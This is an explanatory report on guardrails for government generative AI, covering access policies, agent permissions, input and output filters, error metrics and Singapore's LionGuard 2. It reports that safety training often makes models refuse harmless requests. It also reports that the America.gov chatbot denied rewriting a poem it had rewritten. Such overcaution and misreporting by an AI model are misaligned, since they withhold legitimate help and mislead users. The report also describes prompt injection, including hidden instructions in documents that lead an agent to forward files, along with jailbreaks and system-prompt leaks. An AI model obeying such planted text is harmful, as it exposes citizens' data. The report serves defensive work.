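# Guardrails for generative AI deployed by government: what they are and how they are set

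## What a guardrail is and where government needs one

Guardrails for generative AI are the technical controls, rules and human checks that limit what a deployed AI system takes in, produces or does. Government bodies use them on software that drafts letters and briefings, summarises case files and answers questions from the public. A guardrail may be code, such as a filter that blocks requests containing a tax number. It may also be a rule in a staff policy, a clause in a supplier's contract, or an official who reads a draft before it goes out.

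### How a language model produces text

Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt. *AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance on generative AI, outlines how this works. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and passes the numbers through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for each token that could come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without checking any statement against a source.

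A model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can bring different answers. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature, but even a temperature of zero does not remove the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an older small model, gpt-4o-mini, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs of an identical prompt at temperature zero. The wording overlapped heavily, so many of the differences were probably cosmetic. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), one technical reason for variation is that the token probabilities themselves shift slightly between runs. The shift matters a good deal for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all where one token is nearly certain. One good answer in testing is therefore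 weak evidence that later answers to the same question will be good.

Answers can also be fluent and false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, their proof implies that the resulting model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give that answer no points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing gives a higher expected score. The researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

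Developers have since reduced the guessing. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of false answers. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 4% wrongly and declines or partially answers the rest. An agency may well be using a model other than these two.

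Questions about public services are harder for LLMs than they look. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) put questions drawn from the UK government's website to 11 models, most of them now superseded. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well its claims matched a reference answer. The median score was between 0.86 and 0.96 for every model, but the averages were lower, from 0.75 to 0.87, because a minority of answers were very poor. The models declined to answer less than 2% of the time. Another LLM wrote the reference answers and a small one did the marking, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The pattern is still awkward for an agency because the poor answers are worded as confidently as the good ones.

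Agencies steer a model mainly through the text they give it. A system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about pensions and to write in plain English. The software sends these instructions to the model as text with every request, alongside the user's own words. They make some replies much more likely than others but do not rule any out. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) gives this as the reason that models remain open to jailbreak attempts, which are requests written to make a model ignore its restrictions.

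Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with the model's missing or outdated knowledge. The system searches a chosen set of documents, adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. This helps a great deal when the search finds the right passage and that passage applies to the person asking, but neither is certain. Majithia and colleagues point out that a single government page often carries several conditions, such as one rule for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens, and the model still has to match the rule to the person.

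### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Engineers and administrators use the word "guardrail" differently. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, uses it only for software components, separate from the LLM, that filter or adjust the text going into or out of the model. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, list typical guardrails: banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and monitors that can stop a program before it takes a particular action.

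Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses the word differently in *The 10 guardrails*, which lists duties for an organisation, including naming someone accountable for AI, assessing risk, keeping records and giving people a way to challenge an outcome. The department has since condensed this guidance into six practices. Singapore covers the two meanings in separate documents, with the engineering in GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook* and the governance rules in ministry circulars.

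Technical guardrails and written policies depend on each other. A filter can only apply a policy that somebody has written, and a policy against entering personal data does little unless software or a colleague detects violations.

Both differ from safety training, which the supplier builds into the model before any agency uses it. In the most common method, people rate sample replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that this training often makes models refuse harmless requests. It is also general-purpose, so it isn't tailored to an agency's remit. GovTech gives the example of a chatbot that explains healthcare financing and must not give medical advice, which the supplier may allow its model to give. America.gov, the public chatbot that the US government launched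 in September 2026, showed a milder version of this problem. Dent (2026), in *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, reported that it would rewrite the poem that ends the video game and then deny having done so. Suppliers do not train models to avoid poetry, so the deployer is responsible for keeping a government service to government business.

Mathematics limits what a technical guardrail can guarantee. Amer and colleagues treat a guardrail as a program that reads each output and either blocks or passes it. A perfect one blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. They prove that, for a model able to produce any text, a perfect guardrail exists only if some algorithm can decide for every possible text whether it breaks the rule, because the guardrail would itself be that algorithm. A list of banned phrases meets this condition,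 but a general rule about whether statements are true, or about what code will do when it runs, does not. Any guardrail for such a rule will misjudge infinitely many texts.

The theorem counts possible texts and does not measure how often mistakes occur in practice, so it is not an argument against filters. It does matter for how an agency words its requirements. No output check can meet the requirement "The chatbot must never give false advice", and Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead. An agency can still require that "The tool must not open a file that this user is not allowed to see", because software can check each attempt and block it.

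### One request, step by step

Suppose a benefits officer asks an internal assistant whether a claimant's file shows a change in working hours this year. In a well-equipped system, the request passes through seven steps.

1. The system confirms who the officer is and which files they may open. This permission check matters more than it used to, because, as the UK government warns in *AI Insights*, an AI tool may reach any data that its user can reach. Old folders with careless access settings become searchable in plain English.
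2. An input filter reads the request before the model does. It looks for abuse, jailbreak attempts and personal data that the task does not need.
3. The retrieval software searches for relevant passages. Here the guardrail is the list of places it may look: GovTech's *Abstract Architecture for LLM Application* confines retrieval to approved sources, whether on the internet or on the government's own network.
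4. The software joins the system prompt, the passages and the officer's question into one long prompt, and the model writes a reply. The system prompt and the supplier's safety training both act at this point.
5. An output filter checks the reply for harmful content, personal details, leaked system instructions or claims that the passages do not support. It typically gives the text a score and blocks or flags anything above a threshold, which means that it will sometimes stop acceptable text and sometimes let bad text through.
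6. The officer reads the reply against the file before relying on it. This is human review, and an agency may require it for every output or only for some.
7. The system logs the request and the reply. A log prevents nothing at the time, but without one nobody can investigate a complaint or notice that the same error keeps recurring.

GovTech compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. This works only if the holes fall in different places, and a mistake in retrieval (step 3) can pass through every later check. If retrieval fetches last year's benefit rates, the model will repeat them, the output filter will pass the reply because it matches its source, and the officer will see a figure backed by an official document.

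### Three types of use

Agencies choose guardrails for a use case, meaning one AI tool applied to one task in one setting. Because the same model can have both harmless and dangerous uses, governments sort uses by risk before they prescribe controls. Three types of use case cover much of what governments do with generative AI.

A drafting assistant helps staff to write. One example is Singapore's Pair, which is available on every government-issued device for research, drafting and analysis, according to GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025). An author who knows the subject can spot and delete the assistant's errors, but authors do miss some. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents and the errors embarrassed governments. Such errors first damage the document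 and the agency's credibility, but a policy based on invented evidence can then affect many people.

When a tool summarises case files, an official still makes the decision about a particular person, but bases it partly on the summary. Omissions are the worst problem. An official can detect an invented statement by checking the file, but nothing in the summary shows that a medical letter has been left out. Reading the whole file would reveal the omission but use up the time the tool was meant to save. GovTech retains human oversight for all AI-assisted decisions that affect citizens, but how much protection this gives depends on what the official reads.

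A public chatbot's answers reach people without anyone checking them first. The UK's Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat in its app in May as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found it helpful for pointing people to the right place, though its accuracy may still be limited. Malaysia's MyGOV chatbot can also retrieve a user's personal government records, so it can do harm by disclosing a record as well as by misinforming. SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026) reports that it still answered some basic questions incorrectly.

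Majithia and colleagues describe the harm from a wrong answer about public services as "likely invisible". Someone wrongly told that they do not qualify for a benefit will probably not apply, so the agency will have no refusal or complaint to examine. A small error had visible consequences in an Australian case, though the chatbot was a commercial one. The incident tracker Bureau of AI describes the case in *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*. A company wanted to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks and asked ChatGPT how to file. The company sent its application to the address ChatGPT gave, which did not exist, and missed the deadline. The commissioner refused to give it more time.

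### Why government differs from a private deployer

Businesses face many of the same errors, but their customers can leave. People who need to file taxes or apply for asylum have to use the agency responsible. An agency therefore can't rely on losing customers as a sign that its service is failing, and the people who depend most on public services are the least able to avoid a bad tool.

A government chatbot's answers also carry official authority. For questions about UK government services, Majithia and colleagues treat the text on the government's own website as the only authoritative source, so a user has nowhere better to check. On its first day, the America.gov chatbot stated that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, and opposition politicians circulated the answer as an admission by the administration. A day later,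 the chatbot replied to the same question, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times, in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), could not establish whether officials had changed the settings. If they had, the change would have been both a technical guardrail and a political act. Governments have good reason to publish the limits on what their chatbots discuss, because those limits also restrict what the state will tell people.

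A public body may generally act only within its legal powers, and it often has to give reasons that a court or tribunal can examine. An LLM can produce reasons, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, and they may not reflect how anyone reached the decision. The official has to be able to supply the real ones. Private deployers have legal duties too. The Australian department's *Applying and adopting the standard through examples* describes a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. An airline can settle such a mistake by paying, but a benefits agency often cannot, because it may pay only what the law allows, even if its chatbot promised more.

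Governments must also keep records for auditors, appeals and freedom-of-information requests. The log at the end of the request path also serves this purpose, and it may be the only evidence of what an official saw before deciding or what a chatbot told a claimant. But the log is also a new store of sensitive material, such as what people tell a benefits chatbot about their debts and illnesses, so it needs access limits and its own deletion date.

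## Access rules: who may use which tool, with what data

An access rule determines who may use an AI tool, and with what information, before anyone types a prompt. The choice of tool matters because it affects where the text goes. An official who pastes a letter into a free public chatbot sends it outside the agency, to a supplier that may keep it and train later models on it. If the official uses a tool the agency has licensed or runs itself, the agency's contract and security controls apply.

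In the United States, the main instruction to write such rules is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, known as M-25-21. It gave federal agencies 270 days from 3 April 2025, until 29 December, to develop a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms". This is weaker than a strict requirement, because the memorandum states that agencies "should" write this policy but "must" do other things, such as keep an inventory of their AI uses. Each agency decides what its policy contains.

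### Sorting data, tools and people

Agencies already sort their information by sensitivity, and an AI policy can use those classes to specify which tools may receive which information. In the State of Oregon's *Interim Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, Level 1 is information that the state has published. US federal agencies have a large class called controlled unclassified information, which laws or policies require them to protect even though it is not secret.

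A tool normally needs security authorisation to handle data above the lowest class. Specialists test the system, and a senior official signs an "authority to operate", accepting the risk that remains. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), US agencies rate systems as low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach could do, and higher ratings require more controls. The reviews can be slow. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, points to a faster route for generative AI platforms, called "20x". It is part of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme that vets cloud services.

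Authorisation covers data protection and doesn't show that a tool's answers are right. M-25-21 keeps it separate from the decision to accept the risks of a particular AI use case. An agency with an authorised chatbot may therefore still have to decide whether officials can use it to summarise asylum claims.

Agencies can enforce an approved-tool list by blocking public chatbots on their networks, but they sometimes grant exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) blocked ChatGPT for most employees but allowed it for Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. He reportedly uploaded documents marked "for official use only" to the public version. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, security sensors detected the uploads in August 2025 and set off several automated warnings. CISA told MeriTalk that the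 permission came "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". The sensors apparently worked, but a warning after an upload can't undo it. An exception for one person still needs a limit on what data that person can enter, especially when their job gives them access to more sensitive documents than most employees can see.

### Three policies, clause by clause

The US Department of the Interior, the state of Oregon and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set different rules for public AI tools. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) lets staff use public chatbots, even through personal accounts, if they enter no sensitive data. Oregon limits public tools to published information. In 2024, DWP banned all use of public AI applications "when undertaking DWP business, or on DWP-approved devices"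 (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

The policies of Interior and Oregon cover enough of the same ground to set side by side:

| Clause | Department of the Interior | State of Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | Staff may use them with non-sensitive data | Staff may enter only Level 1 (published) data |
| Other data | Only in tools inside an approved "trust boundary" | Only in systems under a data-sharing or enterprise agreement |
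| Who decides | Users judge how sensitive the data is; IT leadership advises on whether a tool is inside the boundary | The agency's privacy or security team advises; tools for non-public data need a security review and written authorisation |
| Pilots | No separate rule | Agencies should notify the state technology office first and leave out sensitive data |
| Labelling AI text | Name the tool and the date | Name the tool and describe who reviewed the text and how |
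| Training | "Highly encouraged" | Left for agencies to develop alongside a later state framework |

Interior's rule permits employees to use public chatbots, but not with sensitive data. Its examples of such data include "pre-decisional information", meaning material an agency prepares before settling its position. Many draft memos and briefings fit that description. Employees have to recognise sensitive material from its markings or by asking someone, so an employee who reads only the permission could easily break the rule in routine work.

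Oregon's test takes less judgement, since staff need only know whether the state has published the information, but it also stops them from using a public tool on a harmless internal note. DWP's test took no judgement, but technical controls could only partly enforce it, because a department can block a website on its own laptops but not on an employee's phone.

Interior and Oregon both leave little to line managers. Interior relies on users and IT leadership, though supplementary guidance may prohibit particular tools. Oregon sends difficult cases to security and privacy staff. It also advises staff not to use AI to draft messages on sensitive topics that "require a human touch", whatever data is involved.

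Interior also distinguishes between modes of the same AI product. Some products have a "work" mode, which searches the user's email and files, and a "web" mode, which sends content from the prompt over public networks to search the internet. Interior allows sensitive data in a work mode that it has authorised and configured for the purpose, but never in a web mode. Staff can therefore break the rule in an approved product just by switching modes, so the agency would do better to disable web mode where people handle sensitive files.

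### Why agencies built their own platforms

If staff may use AI only on published information, they can't use it for much of their work. According to the State Department's *Generative AI Playbook* (2026), this was why the department spent about a year obtaining a FISMA High authorisation for StateChat, its internal chatbot. A lower rating would have limited staff to non-sensitive material. The High rating allowed the department to connect StateChat to diplomatic cables, internal reports and shared files.

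The department widened access to StateChat in stages. About 150 people tested the first version, many of them specialists in security or AI. It allowed each user one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and had no connection to internal systems. Over the next five months, the tool grew to 8,000 users. Volunteers applied through an automated form and logged in with their department credentials. Starting small let the team find faults while few people depended on the tool. MeriTalk reports that by June 2026 StateChat had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts.

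Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that roughly 55,000 people were trained over two years. That is fewer than the number of users, so unless the two groups were counted differently, several thousand people have used StateChat without training. Staff who want to build applications on the same platform have a separate role, which lets them obtain tools and data but requires them to follow specific rules of behaviour. They have started more than 120 projects.

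An internal platform also gives the government a single place to withdraw a model. In early 2026, after a presidential direction to cancel contracts with Anthropic, the State Department removed the company's Claude models from StateChat, so approval can evidently end for reasons unrelated to security or accuracy. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the replacement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had training data only up to May 2024, about a year earlier than the previous model's, and that staff had to move custom assistants built on Claude to another model.

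The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The platform is cleared for Impact Level 5, which includes controlled unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the start of September, when military versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform, Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about 3 million.

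The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the 1.5 million as daily users. In a statement, however, the Department of War counted everyone who has used the platform, which would include people who tried it only once.

Smaller agencies may lack the money or staff to build a platform. GSA offers them USAi, a shared service with a chatbot, coding help and document summaries. It launched at no cost to agencies, but GSA is considering charging for it from 2027. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told MeriTalk that many agencies have only one or two large cloud suppliers, which limits the models they can use, and that USAi provides a baseline of access. GSA authenticates users, limits how many requests they can make and monitors for prohibited uses. Each agency remains responsible for its users' interaction data under its own AI and privacy policies,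 so it still has to write them.

### What an agent may do

An AI agent is a system in which a model can act through other software, such as by searching a shared drive, sending a message or changing a record. Defense Department staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and the department counted hundreds of thousands after the platform's first six months. The risk also depends on what each agent can do, since one that answers questions from a manual can do far less damage than one that edits payment records.

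Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* quotes the department's chief information officer giving a modest example of what comes next. StateChat should be able to report how much leave an employee has and then submit the leave slip in a different system.

The model does not operate the leave system directly. It generates a structured request, such as "submit leave, 3 to 7 August", and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. An agency can therefore put the guardrail in that software. Unlike an instruction in the system prompt, a block there holds whatever the model generates. Three controls are common:

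- **Read-only access.** The agent's login can view a leave balance but can't change it. For many search and summary tasks this is all an agent needs.
- **Limited connectors.** A connector links the agent to another system. The leave agent needs the leave system and perhaps a calendar, but it has no need of the employee's email or case files.
- **Approval before an action.** The software pauses and shows the employee the dates, and submits the slip only after the employee confirms.

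Connectors need particular care because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read case files but send nothing has no direct way to leak them. If the agency then lets it send email, an instruction hidden in a document it reads could lead it to forward a file to an outsider. Read-only access would not prevent this, since forwarding a file does not alter it. Interior's separation of work and web modes follows similar logic.

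An official who must approve fifty routine actions a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a letter or changing a payment. The approval screen should show the exact recipient and content, because a summary written by the model could repeat the model's mistake.

Staff have been building agents faster than policies have addressed them. The Department of the Interior's policy mentions agents only as an example of a customised tool, and Oregon's guidelines do not cover them. The general data rules in both documents still apply, but neither specifies which records an agent may change or when a person must approve the change.

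### Do bans push staff to unapproved tools?

Critics of strict bans argue that staff who can't get an approved chatbot will use their own, where the agency can't protect the data or see what happened. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of UK local government, participants described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and entering internal case notes. One said their council's traffic to the site showed well over a thousand users a month.

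Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, links this behaviour to a shortage of approved tools. In workplaces where tools and support were scarce, 64% of enthusiastic AI users reported using personal logins, and 70% reported using AI for work without their manager knowing. Google, which sells AI tools to governments, sponsored the survey. The percentages cover only enthusiasts, and without the same figures for well-equipped workplaces, they can't show how much difference the shortage makes.

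Other surveys also show that staff have adopted AI faster than their employers. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) report a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers. In the UK, 55% had used generative AI at work, but only 36% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU, the figures were 65% and 19%. The sample came from an online panel whose members are probably keener on technology than most people. In the United States, 74% of the panel had used some form of AI at work. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup's finding that 43% of public sector employees were using it at least a few times a year in late 2025. The questions differed, but the panel figures are best treated as high estimates.

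Employees who use AI before their employer adopts it are not necessarily breaking a rule. Interior, for example, explicitly allows public tools for some work. Surveys that ask specifically about unapproved use tend to find lower rates. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, about 27% of government professionals admitted to using unsanctioned tools, compared with 34% of professionals across all industries, even though governments may have stricter rules than other employers.

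There is also evidence that a lack of encouragement simply reduces use. In Public First's poorly equipped workplaces, 33% of the people who used AI in their private lives never used it at work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found a similar pattern among 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Where the employer offered no encouragement, tool or training, 41% had used a chatbot at work. The share was 76% where the employer offered only encouragement, and 93% where it offered all three. The survey covered 11 occupations in public and private workplaces. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, so the survey is better evidence of what happens when employers do nothing than of what happens when they ban chatbots.

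Many staff do not know the rules they are supposed to follow. A New Zealand union surveyed 900 members, and the NZ Herald reports that 58% had not been told what they must keep out of public AI tools. Only 12% of those using AI had received training. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 8% of UK respondents had heard of the government's main framework for generative AI, published 14 months earlier. The true share may be lower, since 9% of Americans also claimed to know it. The Pentagon had a similar problem with GenAI.mil, a tool it wanted people to use. Michael attributed its slow start partly to confusion about where to find it.

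None of these figures compares unapproved use in similar agencies with and without a ban, so they don't properly test the critics' argument. Not all unofficial use should be read as defiance. A ban probably lowers total use but makes the remaining use harder to see. Whether less data leaks overall depends on what the remaining users enter, and a few people pasting in case notes could outweigh many who only polish emails. An agency that blocks public chatbots therefore has good reason to provide an approved one at the same time and to show staff at login which data they may enter.

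## Filters on what goes in and what comes out

Access rules rely on people following them, and staff will sometimes paste in a tax number despite a warning on the login screen. A filter checks the text itself. A rule or a classifier gives the text a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. A rule can be as simple as a pattern that matches the format of a tax number, which gives a score of either 0 or 1. A classifier is a model, usually far smaller than the LLM it protects, trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a text belongs to a category such as hate speech.

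The system can then block the text, flag it for human review, mask part of it (for instance, by replacing a name with a placeholder) or pass it unchanged. The right action depends on the category. If someone tells a benefits chatbot that they want to die, the service would do much better to show a crisis line than a standard error notice.

GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), a guide to the Singapore government's Sentinel filter service, shows three filters scoring the same text, "repeat water non-stop". The harmful-content filter scores it 0 in every category, the jailbreak filter 0.98, and the off-topic filter 0.29. With every threshold at 0.5, the system would block the text because of its jailbreak score alone. A score of 0.98 means a 98% chance that the text belongs to the category only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of texts with that score do belong to it. Developers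 have to check this against labelled data. Without that check, a threshold of 0.5 on one filter may be much stricter than 0.5 on another.

### The filters in Sentinel

Sentinel runs several filters behind one connection, so an agency can add them to a chatbot without building its own. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*, some of the filters come from GovTech and others from outside suppliers. In May 2025, GovTech's *Sentinel* page labelled the service a proof of concept, but its *LionGuard* page now describes Sentinel as a managed service for public agencies. GovTech also offers agencies Litmus, a tool for testing AI applications.

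The harmful-content filter, LionGuard, can check both requests and replies. It scores a text against categories of harm that it has learned from examples. Because it scores only the text, it makes mistakes when the reason for the text matters. For example, a social worker who asks for a summary of a domestic abuse file is submitting violent text for a good reason. An agency may need a higher threshold for blocking violent text in that use case than in a public chatbot.

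GovTech built Cloak, a tool for detecting personal data that recognises Singaporean names and addresses. GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* also suggests Presidio, an open-source alternative, and simple patterns for basic detection. A pattern works well for identity numbers, which have a fixed format, but it will also match an invoice number in the same format. Names are harder to detect because many are also ordinary words. A text can also identify someone without naming them, as "the only midwife on the island" does. Masking names can cause errors too. If the software replaces both parents' names in a custody file with the same placeholder, the model can't tell the parents apart.

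Prompt injection hides instructions in the input, such as a line in an uploaded letter that tells the model to abandon its task. Sentinel checks for this with PromptGuard, a classifier trained on known attacks, and GovTech warns that new kinds of attack may get past it. Amer and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data against older injection attacks, but that an LLM's prompt has no such boundary. GovTech therefore advises agencies to use structured fields instead of free text where they can, and to check that an uploaded résumé really is a résumé. Documents that a tool retrieves need the same check, because a filter that scores only the user's question doesn't examine them.

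A filter for leaked system prompts compares each reply with the system prompt, either by counting shared words or by measuring similarity of meaning. Counting shared words misses paraphrases. Both methods can also flag a good reply, such as "I can only answer questions about pensions", which repeats an instruction the user needs to know. Some leaks will get through, so agencies should keep passwords and confidential rules out of the system prompt.

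The last type compares an answer with the passages the system retrieved. Fiddler, which sells such a filter, scores answers from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported) and suggests a threshold of 0.5. Here the system blocks or flags low scores instead of high ones, so Fiddler's sample answer, at 0.194, would fail. The filter can't detect mistakes in the passages, or cases where a correctly quoted rule doesn't apply to the person asking.

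GovTech names hallucination among the risks that Sentinel addresses, but its list of available filters does not include one for hallucination. Agencies could benefit from such a filter. In GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, models refused an average of 88% of harmful requests set in Singaporean contexts, but averaged only 58% on a test of whether they recognise questions that their sources do not cover. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest that suppliers' own training does more to prevent harmful content than unsupported answers.

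### Counting a filter's errors

A miss lets through text that the filter should stop, and a false block stops acceptable text. Three ratios describe how often these happen:

- Recall = hostile requests caught ÷ all hostile requests
- False-positive rate = acceptable requests blocked ÷ all acceptable requests
- Precision = hostile requests caught ÷ all requests blocked

Suppose a public chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 2% of them hostile, and its input filter catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

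| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The precision is 190 ÷ (190 + 98), or 66%, so about one in three blocked requests is acceptable. This share is high despite a false-positive rate of only 1% because acceptable requests outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1.

Precision thus depends on the traffic as well as the filter. If p is the hostile share of requests, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

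precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F).

The same filter's precision drops to 16% if only 0.2% of requests are hostile, and rises to 99% on a test set that is half hostile. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless the agency knows the mix of texts used in the test. Overall accuracy is even less informative, since a filter that never blocked anything would classify about 98% of these 10,000 requests correctly.

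How much 98 false blocks matter depends on who receives them. An official can rephrase a request or complain to the IT desk, but a member of the public may give up. *Output guardrails*, the GOV.UK Chat team's record of design decisions, singles out false positives because they would restrict what the service can do for people. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses, so the best setting depends on which error does more harm.

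Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The filter in the example has an F1 score of 0.78, or 78 on the 100-point scale that many papers use. F1 leaves out the 9,702 requests that the filter correctly passed, so it is a poor measure of how a filter treats ordinary users.

### LionGuard 2, a filter built for one country

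Most filters work best on standard English, but many Singaporeans write in Singlish, which mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the harmful-content filter that GovTech built for this setting and runs on its AI Guardian platform.

The filter scores six categories: hateful text, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. All except insults and violence have two levels of severity, so an agency can block the worse level and only flag the milder one. For example, hateful text is divided into discriminatory remarks and hate speech, and misconduct into socially unacceptable and illegal acts.

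These categories reflect policy choices. The labelling instructions define hateful text by eight traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect, including race, religion, age and disability. Sexuality is not one of them, so an attack on gay people counts as an insult rather than hate. An agency that adopts a filter from another country or a company also takes on the definitions built into it.

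LionGuard 2 has two parts. The first is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. GovTech uses an OpenAI model for this part, without modification. The second part is a small classifier that turns the numbers into a score for each category and an overall score for "unsafe". Where a category has two levels, the classifier gives a probability for each, and the probability of the severe level cannot exceed that of the mild one. Anything that counts as hate speech therefore also counts as discriminatory.

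Only the small classifier needs training, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. Tan and colleagues also adapted Llama Guard 3, a much larger filter from Meta, which took 16 hours on a specialised chip. In this early trial, the larger model scored 4 points higher on one Singlish test and about the same on another. Quick retraining makes it easier for a filter to keep up with slang.

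The design also creates a privacy problem. An embedding model on OpenAI's servers has to process each text before LionGuard 2 can score it, so an agency that uses the filter to keep personal data away from outside suppliers would be sending that data to OpenAI. GovTech has since released version 2.1, which uses a Google embedding model, and a "lite" version whose embedding model an agency can download and run itself.

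GovTech trained the classifier on 26,207 texts. About 78% were comments from Singaporean online forums, and the rest were texts from English-language datasets and comments that an LLM had rewritten as chatbot requests. The team chose three LLMs for their agreement with six human labellers, had them label every text, and discarded any text on which the three disagreed. This improved the results but probably also removed many of the borderline cases that are hardest to classify.

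Most of the improvement came from local data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for the two together. A version trained with machine-translated Malay and Tamil texts scored only 23.1 on a Tamil test, compared with 66.5 for the final version. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translating model lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context.

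### How it compares with general-purpose filters

The main comparison uses RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts from *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They built the set in Singlish and had an LLM translate it into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with checks by language experts. The table gives F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5. The first five rows come from Tan and colleagues. The scores for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, two newer general-purpose filters, come from *Lost in Localization*, and the bottom row is calculated.

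| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
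| Blocking every text | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

LionGuard 2 scores well above the older filters on Singlish and Chinese. Newer filters score higher than LionGuard 2 on Malay and Tamil and nearly as high on Chinese, so a government considering its own filter should check whether the latest general-purpose filters already cover its languages. Differences of a few points between the two papers are not reliable, because the papers report somewhat different scores even for the same filter.

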